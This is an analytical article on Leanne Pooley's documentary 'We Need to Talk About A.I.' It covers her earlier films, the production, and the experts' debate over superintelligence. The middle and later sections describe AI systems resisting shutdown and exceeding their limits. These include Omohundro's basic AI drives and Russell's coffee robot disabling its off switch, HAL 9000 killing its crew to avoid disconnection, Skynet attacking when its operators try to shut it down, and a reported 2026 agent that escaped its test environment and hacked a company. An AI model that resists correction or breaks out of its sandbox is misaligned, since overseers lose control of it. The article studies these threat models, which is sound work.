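# Leanne Pooley's documentary "We Need to Talk About A.I."

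## Leanne Pooley and the making of the film

*We Need to Talk About A.I.* is a 2020 New Zealand documentary about the prospect of machines more capable than people. Leanne Pooley wrote and directed the 86-minute film. Keir Dullea, who played the astronaut Dave Bowman in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, narrates it. Scientists, philosophers and the film-maker James Cameron appear in separate interviews and disagree about whether such machines would endanger humanity.

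Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. A superintelligence would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The singularity is the supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes unpredictable. Superintelligence did not exist when Pooley made the film, so she had no event to document. This is an odd position for a documentary maker, but her earlier work had prepared her for it better than one might expect.

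### Pooley's earlier films

Pooley comes from Winnipeg, Canada, and moved to New Zealand in 1985 after meeting her future husband, according to *Leanne Pooley*, a profile on NZ On Screen, the country's online film and television archive. She learned to direct on *First Hand*, an early-1990s television series that sent young film-makers out with their own video cameras. In 1992 she left for England, where she worked for the BBC, ITV and Channel 4.

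The nearest precedents for the AI film are programmes about where a technology might lead, which Pooley made in Britain a quarter of a century earlier. The *Filmography* on the website of her company, Spacific Films, lists a 1993 programme on transplanting pigs' organs into people and *Brave New World* (1994), on what genetic research meant for reproductive technology. She also directed four programmes of *Big Science* (1994), a weekly BBC series on the moral, ethical and philosophical implications of modern science.

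After she returned to New Zealand (in 1997 according to NZ On Screen, in 1999 by her own account), Pooley turned mostly to portraits and history. *Haunting Douglas* (2003) is about the dancer Douglas Wright. *The Promise* (2005) follows Lesley Martin, a euthanasia campaigner who went to prison for attempting to murder her mother. According to NZ On Screen, Pooley was normally no fan of "topic" films, but she was interested in Martin as the kind of person who would give up everything for a cause. Her biggest success, *The Topp Twins: Untouchable Girls* (2009), was also a portrait. It combines a live concert with the lives of Lynda and Jools Topp, yodelling lesbian twins and political activists. It won more than twenty festival awards and took $1.85 million at the New Zealand box office. *We Need to Talk About A.I.* is an outlier among these films because it is a topic film.

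Pooley thinks any documentary needs the same things as fiction: characters people identify with, a turning point at the end of the first act, a climax, changes of pace and a little humour. She gave her fullest account of this in *TIFF15*, an interview with Alex Heeney (2015) for the film site Seventh Row. She plans on paper, writing out the scenes in order and checking whether a character has vanished for half an hour, or whether the audience has had too much darkness and needs a rest. She also thinks most documentaries are too long. The film she was then promoting ran 85 minutes, which she called about as short as a feature can be, and the AI film is one minute longer.

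That 2015 film was *25 April*, an animated documentary about the Gallipoli campaign of 1915. Pooley made it two years after *Beyond the Edge*, a 3D account of Edmund Hillary's ascent of Everest. Both films had to show things that no camera had recorded. Pooley told the film site HeyUGuys that the Everest expedition's photographs stopped after the South Col, the saddle below the summit. She re-created the rest with actors in New Zealand's Southern Alps and a climbing cameraman in the Himalayas. She used 3D to bring viewers as close as they would ever come to standing on the summit. She used only the voices of her interviewees, because cutting to someone in a chair would have interrupted the audience's sense of being on the mountain.

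For *25 April* there was even less to photograph, since the soldiers and nurses were dead. Animation Magazine's *Drawing the Battle Lines* (2016) has Pooley's account of the procedure:

- She and her researchers spent a year reading diaries, letters and memoirs, and chose six people.
- She and her editor, Tim Woodhouse, turned what the six had written into interview answers, keeping close to the original words.
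- Six actors learned the parts, and Pooley interviewed them as she would have interviewed the real people. Motion-capture rigs recorded their faces for the animators.
- The team cut the interviews into something like a 90-minute radio documentary and storyboarded every scene around it before the animation began.

Pooley set the interviews in about 1920, when the veterans were still young, which no live-action documentary could have done. She also used animation for metaphors, such as blood turning into poppies. She told the magazine that it let her explore "themes and ideas I would otherwise struggle to illustrate" and that she hoped to use it again.

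A director with these habits might suit a film about superintelligence, and the subject also has a thematic link to Everest. Pooley was fascinated that in 1953 nobody knew whether the climb was possible, or whether a climber's brain would haemorrhage at the summit. The first American to reach the top told her that the last steep step looked terribly hard, but that he knew Hillary had done it. People trying to build AGI have no such predecessor, so they are in Hillary's position. The comparison is limited, since a failure on Everest would have killed only the climbers.

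Both earlier films were based on a record of real events. Pooley told Heeney that the word "documentary" lets an audience relax into the sense that this happened. When a member of a test audience complained that it was a cliché to show Māori soldiers performing a haka, she answered that they did perform one. She can't say the same of a machine that nobody has built, but she can document what informed people expect, which is presumably why the AI film relies so heavily on talking heads. In *25 April* she kept them as "an orienting point" for viewers unused to animated documentary, whereas the AI film depends on them to make its argument.

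According to NZ On Screen's *We Need to Talk about A.I* page, Pooley surrounded the interviews with graphics, archive footage, a half-menacing electronic score and scenes from science-fiction films. Jeffrey Sanzel, who reviewed the film for the American outlet TBR News Media, counted dozens of clips from news broadcasts and nearly a hundred years of science-fiction cinema, and found the pace breakneck. Many of the film's pictures of the future are therefore ones that other directors invented for stories in which something usually has to go wrong. Using them differs from drawing a soldier's diary, and it tilts the imagery towards disaster whatever the interviewees are saying.

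Pooley's other feature of 2020, *The Girl on the Bridge*, follows Jazz Thornton, a 22-year-old suicide survivor and mental health campaigner, through two years of trying to tell the story of a friend who died. The two films came out within months of each other, after Pooley had been through breast cancer during the last stages of making *25 April*. *We Need to Talk About A.I.* has no central character like Thornton, so it has to get its drama from disagreement. That fits Pooley's outlook. She told the NZ Herald that her work had taught her that few things are black and white, and that "truth" is itself a subjective word. This seems right about people but applies less well to forecasts, because a superintelligence either would or would not escape human control, and some of her interviewees will turn out to have been wrong.

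### Production and release

Matthew Metcalfe, who had made *Beyond the Edge* and *25 April* with Pooley, produced the film for GFC Films. Much of the crew also knew her methods. GFC Films' *We Need to Talk About A.I* page credits Woodhouse as editor, Fraser Brown as executive producer, and John Cavill, David Paul and Thomas Burstyn as cinematographers. Woodhouse had written *Shackleton's Captain* (2012) and *25 April* with Pooley, but Spacific Films' *We Need To Talk About Ai* page lists her as the AI film's only writer. Sean Donnelly, who records as SJD, composed the score. The New Zealand Film Commission supported the production through the domestic branch of the New Zealand Screen Production Grant, a government rebate on a production's spending in the country. Universal Pictures released the film.

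The film's copyright notices differ in year and owner. Apple TV's *We Need to Talk About A.I* page has a 2017 notice in the name of GFC (A.I.) Limited. Universal Pictures' *We Need to Talk About A.I* page has a 2020 notice that adds a second owner, The Singularity Doc UK Limited. That company was formed on 16 January 2018, according to Endole's *The Singularity Doc UK Limited*, an entry in a British business directory. The company's name may preserve a working title for the film.

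The film was released online in stages because Covid-19 had closed the cinemas. The Danish Film Institute's *We Need to Talk About A.I* entry dates the Danish release to 6 April 2020. Pooley's site announced an online release on 20 April, without naming a country. The American release followed on 18 May, according to *Universal Pictures Documentary*, a post by Steve Omohundro, one of the interviewees. NZ On Screen's *We Need to Talk about A.I* listing gives the year as 2021, but it also gives a length of one minute, so the year probably belongs to the trailer. Apple and Microsoft list the running time as 86 minutes, the Danish Film Institute as 83 and Universal as 92. Playing an 86-minute film at European video's 25 frames a second instead of cinema's 24 would shorten it to about 83 minutes, but this does not explain Universal's figure.

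It is not publicly known when Pooley filmed the interviews. The 2017 copyright notice suggests that the project existed by then, though a company can claim copyright in a script or proposal long before filming begins. She therefore most likely filmed them between 2017 and 2019, and the latest possible date is early 2020.

Everyone in the film was speaking before the paper that introduced GPT-3 appeared. OpenAI researchers posted that paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", on 28 May 2020, ten days after the film's American release. GPT-3 was a language model that could attempt a new task after reading a few written examples of it, with no further training.

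### Pooley on the urgency of the subject

Pooley seems to have said little in public about the film, and nothing that explains why she took it on. She told the Santa Barbara Independent (2016) that Metcalfe had approached her about *25 April*. The AI film may have begun the same way, but neither of them appears to have said so. The public broadcaster RNZ's *Leanne Pooley* page collects eleven items on her and her work, including interviews about Everest, Gallipoli, *The Girl on the Bridge* and a choir competition, but none of them names the AI film.

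The short descriptions she has published are balanced and nearly interchangeable. In her Spacific Films filmography, the question is whether AGI's "enormous benefits" outweigh its "exponential risks". In her biography on the same site, *About Leanne Pooley Filmmaker*, the risk is "existential" and the benefits are "exponential". The publicity was less careful. Universal's synopsis, which the film commission and Pooley's site also use, describes superintelligence as more likely every day and potentially the biggest threat humanity has ever faced. The synopsis in Microsoft's online store describes experts clashing over whether the promise outweighs the risk, which is closer to the film's design. GFC's version describes computers that will soon design and program themselves, with each generation producing a smarter one. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, and whether it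 would happen is disputed.

Pooley's one substantial statement comes from episode 15 of the podcast of the AI Asia Pacific Institute, an organisation that works on AI policy in the region. The episode dates from 2020, probably the middle of the year or a little later, because the institute called the film "recently released" and, five episodes later, the podcast mentions research published that August. Pooley's main point was that "there is an urgency around the conversation", however far away AGI may be. Her reasons were that AI is already affecting people's lives and will affect their children's, and that nobody knows how much time is left before it is too late to have the conversation.

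The first reason is sound, but it only supports public scrutiny of the systems now in use. Someone who thinks AGI is three centuries off, or impossible, can accept that and still have no reason to discuss superintelligence, which is the focus of much of the film. The case for discussing superintelligence depends entirely on the second reason.

Not knowing how much time there is does not by itself make the debate urgent. Suppose public debate takes ten years to produce rules that work. If it starts now, the rules arrive in year 10, and if it starts in ten years, they arrive in year 20. Waiting does harm only if the deadline falls between those dates, since both plans fail if it comes earlier and both succeed if it comes later. The expected harm from waiting therefore depends on how likely the deadline is to fall in that period. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can wait with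 little worry, unless the stakes are enormous. Someone who puts it at one in five would lose, on average, a fifth of the debate's value by waiting.

Not knowing when AGI will come makes the very low figure hard to defend. Anyone who puts the chance at one in a thousand is claiming to know a good deal about the timing, and Pooley's premise is that nobody does. She also sets the deadline in the right place, because talk could stop being useful well before AGI arrives, once companies and governments have committed themselves too far to turn back.

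People who debate a technology before it exists may picture the wrong machine and write rules for that, and public attention given to a distant danger leaves less for a near one. These would be serious objections to an early ban or costly regulation. They are weaker objections to a conversation, which is all Pooley asks for and which people can correct as they learn more. Her argument is good enough to justify that conversation, provided one accepts that an early deadline is a real possibility.

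## Experts for and against the danger of superintelligence

The two official synopses describe the film differently. The New Zealand Film Commission's synopsis uses the phrase "single biggest threat to humanity" and treats the danger as settled. Microsoft's synopsis mentions clashing experts, but it too assumes there is a risk, which some of the interviewees would not accept, and the only question it raises is whether the gains are worth it.

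Reviews suggest that Pooley's film largely presents both sides. Greg Wheeler, reviewing it for The Review Geek, described some incredulous scientists dismissing the danger as science fiction and others warning against dismissing it. According to Sanzel, the scientists mostly agree that Hollywood has given people the wrong idea of AI, but later disagree about how dangerous it is. Omohundro, who is worried about the danger, called the film even-handed.

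The cast list on Cinema Clock, a film listings site, has 21 people besides Dullea, and the positions of eight of them are easy to identify. Reviewers seldom say who expressed which opinion, but these eight had stated their views elsewhere, mostly between 2014 and 2020. They may have expressed them differently to Pooley.

Five of the film's experts were worried about superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to rebuild his field around the problem. Omohundro had been warning since 2008 that even a chess-playing robot could turn dangerous, but he wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that he had seen no evidence that giving machines good goals was extremely hard. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and philosopher, gave a TED talk on the danger in 2016. Max Tegmark, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute,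 which has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, wrote *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015), a book on the danger and on ways of confining a superintelligence.

The three doubters were Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that created the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner; Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence; and Grady Booch, a software engineer at IBM.

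### Machines that design better machines

The argument for danger starts with recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, predicted in 1965 that self-improving machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Turing had warned in a 1951 radio address that a thinking machine might outthink people. Russell opens *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* with Turing's warning and credits Good with adding self-improvement to it.

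In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explained why a machine might start improving itself unprompted. A faster algorithm or a better way of learning would help it pursue almost any goal for the rest of its existence. Programmers could forbid self-modification, but a capable machine would try to get around the ban, perhaps by building a second system to do the computing it isn't allowed to do itself.

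Whether this becomes an explosion depends on how long each generation takes to design the next. Suppose the first takes 12 months. The table shows the month each generation would finish under two assumptions.

| Generation | Each takes half as long as the last | Each takes 10% longer than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 | 25 |
| 3 | 21 | 40 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 73 |
| 10 | 23.98 | 191 |

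On the halving schedule, the generations take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 months and so on. The total never passes 24 months, so infinitely many generations fit into two years. On the other schedule, ten generations take about 16 years and the waits keep getting longer, so machines still improve but there is no explosion. In its synopsis, GFC Films promises smarter AI at an "exponential pace", but neither column shows exponential growth in the strict sense. That would require a fixed doubling time, for example if every generation took 12 months and doubled the machine's ability.

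The last steps of the halving column are implausible. Its eleventh generation would take under nine hours, and it is hard to see how anyone could make new chips or finish a large training run in that time. But the halving could matter even if it stopped early. If the interval shrank to a month and stayed there, twelve new generations would arrive each year from about the end of the second year.

*Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) sets out the three premises from which Harris argued for superintelligence: intelligence is information processing in physical systems, people will go on improving their machines, and humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. These premises are hard to reject, but they are compatible with either side's view because they don't show how fast machines will improve. Harris based his claim about speed on hardware. He said circuits run about a million times faster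 than biochemistry, so a machine no cleverer than a team at MIT would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. That holds only for work that consists entirely of thinking, since faster circuits would not shorten an experiment that takes a month.

The worry about superintelligence has changed little since the film. *The AI Doc* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, raises the possibility that people will be using ChatGPT as normal one day and face a superintelligence the next. That could happen if each generation of AI took half as long to arrive as the last, once the intervals had become very short. If each generation took longer than the last, there would be years of warning.

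### Why a machine might resist shutdown

Omohundro argues that people may not be able to keep a rapidly improving machine harmless by turning it off, because the machine has a reason to prevent this whatever its goal. A machine whose goal is to play good chess, for example, can't play once it is off, so staying on serves its goal. By the same reasoning, it has reason to acquire resources, copy itself and resist attempts to change its goal. Omohundro called these tendencies the "basic AI drives". He allows for exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but thinks they matter little for real systems.

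In Russell's version, someone sends a robot to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot is certain to succeed if it stays on, but there is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off on the way. It then has a 90% chance of fetching the coffee if it leaves its off switch alone, and a 100% chance if it disables the switch. Nothing in the goal counts against disabling the switch, so the goal alone favours doing so, even if the robot has no fear of death. This would still be true if disabling the switch carried a 5% risk of ruining the errand.

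HumanProgress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that this reasoning wrongly likens AI to creatures that evolved, whereas people control a properly designed system's goals from outside and can make them conditional. The objection about evolution fails, because the coffee robot's reasoning doesn't involve evolution. The point about conditional goals is stronger, since a robot told to "fetch coffee unless someone stops you" loses nothing when someone stops it. But then the safety comes from the design, and someone has to work out a design that stays safe in a very capable machine, which is what Russell and Omohundro were asking for.

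The switch also matters only if somebody has a reason to press it, so the argument must show that the machine's goal is wrong. Russell thinks a spontaneously evil machine is "vanishingly unlikely". He expects trouble from badly specified goals, like King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Harris compares the result to how people treat ants, which they don't hate but destroy when the ants get in the way.

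Russell proposes building machines that are unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, explains why this uncertainty should keep them from disabling their off switches. In the game, a robot can act on a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot's only aim is to benefit the human, but it doesn't know how good the plan is.

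Suppose the robot gives its plan a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who judges correctly will allow the plan only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. If it were certain the plan was good, it would gain nothing by waiting, because it would have nothing to learn from the human.

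The weak point is human error. In this example, the robot should still defer unless the human decides wrongly more than 40% of the time. Once it has studied people and is 95% sure of its plan, that limit drops to 5%, and few people are that reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that ignoring the human is sometimes right, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. That is fine if the machine's confidence is justified, but a machine that is confident and has misread people would disable the switch when they need it.

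In January 2020, Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* reported the three principles from Russell's book *Human Compatible*: a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour. Russell had already admitted that learning preferences from behaviour is difficult, because people are inconsistent and weak-willed, they want different things, and some of them are evil. He used the example of a chess player who loses without meaning to, which shows that what people do isn't always what they want.

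### The doubters' case

Brooks (2014), in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, told people to relax, arguing that those who worried had confused real progress in recognising patterns with the much harder task of building a machine that has intentions and understands the world. A Roomba circles a dirty patch until the dirt is gone, but it doesn't know that houses or people exist. Brooks argued that a machine would need intent, a deep understanding of humans and some physical means of defeating them to threaten humanity, and he thought this was centuries away. He later told the interviewer Martin Ford that nobody had yet built anything nearly as good as an insect.

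A powerful machine with no idea that people exist could harm them without meaning to, which is Harris's point about ants. But it would have to understand people to stop them from turning it off, so Brooks is right that the danger won't arise until machines understand a good deal. That doesn't show that the danger is centuries away. In the same article, he cites a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI in which experts did no better than laymen. His conclusion that "no one knows, they just guess" also applies to his own prediction.

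Etzioni had better evidence. In an October 2016 Scientific American interview, *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he described a $50,000 prize for software that could take an eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams worked on it for months, and none scored above 60% on the multiple-choice questions alone. He called existing systems "narrow savants". He had also asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who replied, none said within 10 years, 7.5% said 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never.

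Russell was one of the 67.5%. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about timing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) Etzioni was criticising, had asked leading researchers about danger. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell have the stronger argument. Etzioni told Scientific American that AI could "absolutely" spell doom over a thousand years. His remaining argument is that talk of the distant future shouldn't distract from jobs, weapons and discrimination.

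Early in 2020 Etzioni added the more practical argument that there would be warning signs, such as a program that frames its own learning problems, and ample time after they appeared to design off switches. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that by his own account such signs would mean human-level AI was close, while the preparations might take many years. This seems right. If Omohundro is correct, an off switch is also hard to add late, because the problem is in the machine's goals.

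In his TED talk, *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, Booch made three arguments. First, he said that people teach modern AI systems instead of programming them, and pass on their values in the process. A legal assistant that learns the law, for example, also absorbs the mercy and justice in it. Second, he argued that "super knowing is very different than super doing". HAL endangered its crew only because it controlled the whole ship, and a superintelligence would need the same control over the whole world. Third, he told a laughing audience that "we can always unplug them".

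The first of these confuses knowing a value with acting on it. Russell notes that a robot can learn that its owner wants coffee in the morning without wanting coffee itself. In the same way, a legal assistant could learn what people consider merciful and still pursue something else. Russell answered the argument about unplugging in a single line: "As if a superintelligent entity would never think of that." Booch's best argument is that knowing differs from doing, since intelligence gives a machine no power over a dam or a bank that it can't reach. How much this protects people depends on what they connect to the machine, and they have commercial reasons to connect a great deal.

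### Who controls the machine

The second worry in the film is that someone will put AI to evil use, which could happen even if Russell's remedy worked perfectly. According to Sanzel, the interviewees share this fear, and Pooley illustrates it with a quick montage of demagogues. The interviewees say the technology will be driven by greed if companies control it first and used for killing if armies do. They think developing it safely matters more than developing it first, and they hope for regulation but doubt that it will come.

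An obedient superintelligence might be worse in the wrong hands than an unruly one, because its owner could rely on it. The race to build superintelligence also adds to the worry that it will be unruly. A developer who spends six months on safety tests loses the lead to any rival less than six months behind, so both have a reason to cut the tests short, even if they would prefer to be careful.

The value of a lead, like the explosion itself, depends on how long each generation takes compared with the last. If one developer is six months ahead of another and each generation takes half as long as the last, as in the halving schedule, the follower has finished one generation when the leader finishes its fifth. If each generation takes 10% longer than the last, the follower is never more than one generation behind, and there is little to gain by rushing. Harris assumed an extreme version of the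 first case when he called the race "winner-take-all" and said that a six-month lead would amount to 500,000 years. He added that governments that believed this might attack whoever was about to win. The interviewees' claim that humanity has only one chance to get it right also assumes an explosion, since slower progress would leave time to correct mistakes.

### The dispute in late 2026

AI now does some of the research that the self-improvement argument is about. "TasteVal" (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared the Anthropic model Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. It used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each problem, and this efficiency had been doubling about every three months since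 December 2025.

This makes the first step of the argument far more plausible than it was in 2020, but it doesn't mean that development is following the halving schedule. A doubling every three months is ordinary exponential growth, and choosing experiments is only part of building a new model. If experiments take up half of a 12-month generation, and the 2.3-fold gain shortens them in proportion while everything else takes as long as before, the generation would still take 8.6 months. Further gains in experiments alone could not bring it below six months.

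Brooks has made some concessions about language models but none about robots. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) recalls predicting in 2018 that AI's next big thing would arrive no earlier than 2023, and says he had no idea it would be language models. He now expects people to build mechanisms around these models to keep them boxed in. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he kept his forecast that no robot before 2050 will understand its own existence, or understand humans as well as a six-year-old does. He may well be right about robots, but a system doesn't need a body to do AI research. In 2014 he thought that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years, which is hard to reconcile with a model that plans experiments better than specialists.

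In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell still proposed machines that are uncertain about their true objective. Tegmark spoke about control in February 2026, in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute on an ultimatum from the US Department of War. He said that people's safety and rights should not depend on a company's internal decisions, and called on lawmakers to write red lines into law.

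The heads of one of those companies have since come to support part of what the film's interviewees wanted. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (The Next Web, November 2026). Such an agreement would weaken the incentive to race, but by itself it would leave the companies in charge, which Tegmark objects to.

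It would also need a measure that developers can't manipulate. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier", that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

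## HAL 9000, BabyX and the self-driving car as the film's examples

Pooley cannot film a badly specified goal, so she gives viewers more concrete examples: HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968); BabyX, a computer-animated infant that responds to people and learns; and a self-driving car that has to choose whom to hit.

### HAL 9000

Pooley chose Keir Dullea, whose character in *2001* switches HAL off, as the narrator. Sanzel hears "a dry menace" in his delivery and describes him occasionally walking through crowded streets "like a being from an alternate universe". The casting makes the warnings come from someone who seems to have lived through the danger. It also favors one side of a question the experts dispute, because Dullea reminds viewers of a machine that killed four people.

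Stanley Kubrick once considered a narrated prologue and interviews with philosophers and scientists for *2001*, according to POV Magazine's *I'm Sure You'll Agree There's Some Truth in What I Say*. He hired Douglas Rain, the narrator of a Canadian astronomy documentary, for the prologue, then dropped it and had Rain voice HAL. Pooley's documentary is more or less the part Kubrick cut, narrated by Keir Dullea, who played HAL's opponent. Dullea joined a 2018 museum discussion of how *2001* depicts AI, listed in Science on Screen's *2001*, but he seems to have said nothing in public about Pooley's film.

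In *2001*, HAL runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three scientists are in hibernation. HAL reports that a part in the ship's antenna is about to fail. Bowman fetches it and finds nothing wrong, and mission control concludes that HAL has made a mistake. The two men shut themselves in a pod where HAL can't hear them and agree to disconnect HAL's higher functions if the part proves sound, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

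When Poole goes outside to put the part back, HAL sends him tumbling into space. Bowman goes after him in another pod, and HAL turns off the sleepers' life support. It then refuses to let Bowman back in, saying the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Bowman enters through an emergency airlock without a helmet and pulls out HAL's memory units one by one. HAL pleads, says it is afraid, and sings a song it learned when it was new before shutting down.

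Audiences in 1968 had seen dangerous robots, but these generally did someone else's bidding, according to Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023). Kubrick's film leaves HAL's motive unclear, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year attributes it to conflicting orders. HAL was built to report accurately, but its superiors had told it to hide the mission's real purpose from Bowman and Poole. The strain caused HAL's mistake about the antenna, which led to the plan to disconnect it, and HAL killed to prevent that. According to *2001: A Space Odyssey (1968)*, an entry in an online study of computers in cinema, the film sequel *2010* (1984) gives a similar explanation, with HAL's creator complaining that HAL was "told to lie by people who find it easy to lie".

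On this account, HAL's options look like this:

| Option | Reports accurately | Keeps the secret | Finishes the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the crew the truth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Go on lying | No | Yes | No, because the crew disconnects HAL |
| Kill the crew | Yes, because nobody is left to deceive | Yes | Yes |

Killing the crew is the only option that satisfies all of HAL's orders. HAL therefore either had no goal of keeping the crew alive or gave that goal less weight than the mission. This is very close to Russell's worry about badly specified goals, and HAL's resistance to disconnection fits Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on.

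According to Sanzel, Pooley uses HAL as the example of a computer that becomes sentient and stops obeying. This misidentifies the danger, because an unfeeling HAL with the same orders would have the same reasons to kill. Someone who waits for signs of sentience before worrying could therefore miss the danger. Even HAL's plea at the end proves little about sentience, since POV Magazine reports that Kubrick had described the computer as able to "fake emotion and pain".

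HAL is also too easy to beat. It knows that Bowman might try the emergency airlock but underestimates his chances of getting through without a helmet, a mistake that a superintelligence presumably would not make. HAL's trouble begins with a secret order that mission control could have avoided giving by being more honest. Russell instead expects trouble from goals that looked sensible to the people who set them.

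### Hollywood and James Cameron

According to Sanzel, the interviewees repeatedly say that Hollywood has "hijacked" the discussion of AI. Pooley still relies heavily on science fiction clips and interviews James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator* (1984). The film's synopses are also inconsistent about Hollywood. Microsoft's synopsis says Hollywood has exploited the threat of super-intelligent robots for decades, while the New Zealand Film Commission's lists Cameron first among "the world's leading authorities on AI", ahead of Tegmark.

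The interviewees have a point. According to Michigan Public's article, film-makers failed to imagine much of what AI would do, such as making undergraduate writing courses unteachable, though this would not have been very cinematic anyway. But Cameron's story is more plausible than its metal skeletons suggest. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the US military hands its nuclear weapons to a computer network called Skynet. When the network becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, so it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the counterattack will kill its enemies at home. The important elements are the attempted shutdown and the access to weapons. Skynet's self-awareness is as unnecessary as HAL's, and the long war that follows is also misleading, because a superintelligence might not leave people able to fight.

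Cameron has since emphasized weapons himself. In August 2025 he told Rolling Stone that a "Terminator-style apocalypse" could result from joining AI to weapons systems, including nuclear ones, as GamesRadar's *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"* reports. He reasoned that modern war leaves so little time for decisions that only a superintelligence could keep up. This is his best argument, and it applies to much weaker systems too. If one army's software picks targets in seconds while another army waits five minutes for an officer to approve each one, the slower army will be tempted to stop requiring approval.

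Later that year Cameron said that an AI arms race reaching nuclear command was no longer science fiction, according to Ferguson and Freri in *James Cameron opens up on AI, future Terminator films*. He complained that rich people were racing to build superintelligence first, and he was struggling to write a new *Terminator* that wouldn't be obsolete in a year. He isn't hostile to AI in general. In 2024 he joined the board of Stability AI, which makes image generators, and he has been learning to use such tools, according to The A.V. Club.

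In July 2026 an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and hacked into the startup Hugging Face. The incident became known as "Skynet Day", after the AI in James Cameron's films, as Kellman and Bahr (2026) reported in *James Cameron tried to warn us*. The nickname is misleading because nobody had put the agent in charge of missiles, but it fits in that a machine went beyond the limits people had set for it, which is worrying whether or not the machine was conscious.

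### BabyX

Throughout the film, Pooley returns to the teaching of BabyX. According to RNZ, Mark Sagar, who had worked at the visual-effects company Weta Digital, launched BabyX at the University of Auckland in 2013. It looks and behaves like a child of about 18 months. A camera and a microphone record the person in front of the screen, and a simplified brain model produces BabyX's reactions.

When someone speaks to BabyX in a warm, encouraging voice, the pitch and tone activate a circuit for interest, which makes BabyX smile and releases simulated dopamine and oxytocin. The dopamine makes BabyX more likely to repeat what it was doing. Simulated cortisol speeds up its heart and breathing, and simulated norepinephrine makes its movements jerky. BabyX also stores sequences of events, with the emotions attached to them, and uses them to predict what will happen next. According to The Independent,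 an early version could read basic words but often lost focus and stared around the room.

Pooley had good reason to keep returning to BabyX. Her film has no central character, but BabyX comes closest, and viewers can see it learn. It also illustrates the interviewees' remark, reported by Sanzel, that whoever leads in AI must be "the good parent", and Booch's hope that people will pass on their values by teaching. But praise rewards behaviour, and the learner may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a teacher praises a learner for saying "dog" at pictures of dogs, and every picture has grass in it, the learner may come to say "dog" whenever it sees grass.

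BabyX's face is weaker evidence of feeling than its learning is. Soul Machines, the company Sagar co-founded in 2016, also built avatars that ran on simple if–then rules, without BabyX's simulated brain chemistry, but people who tried them often worried that they had hurt the avatars' feelings. A convincing expression is therefore poor evidence of feeling, although BabyX has a somewhat better claim than those avatars because its expressions come from a model of how emotions arise in mammals. Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, says the project aims to create "an electronic consciousness". Its developers were more cautious in 2021, when they thought that nobody could yet wrong BabyX but that a later version might deserve the moral standing of a rat or a mouse. Sagar spoke in 2024 of ethical problems with giving it a permanent long-term memory, according to Silverton Consulting's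 *SIGGRAPH 2024 Keynote*, and the developers have kept that memory limited.

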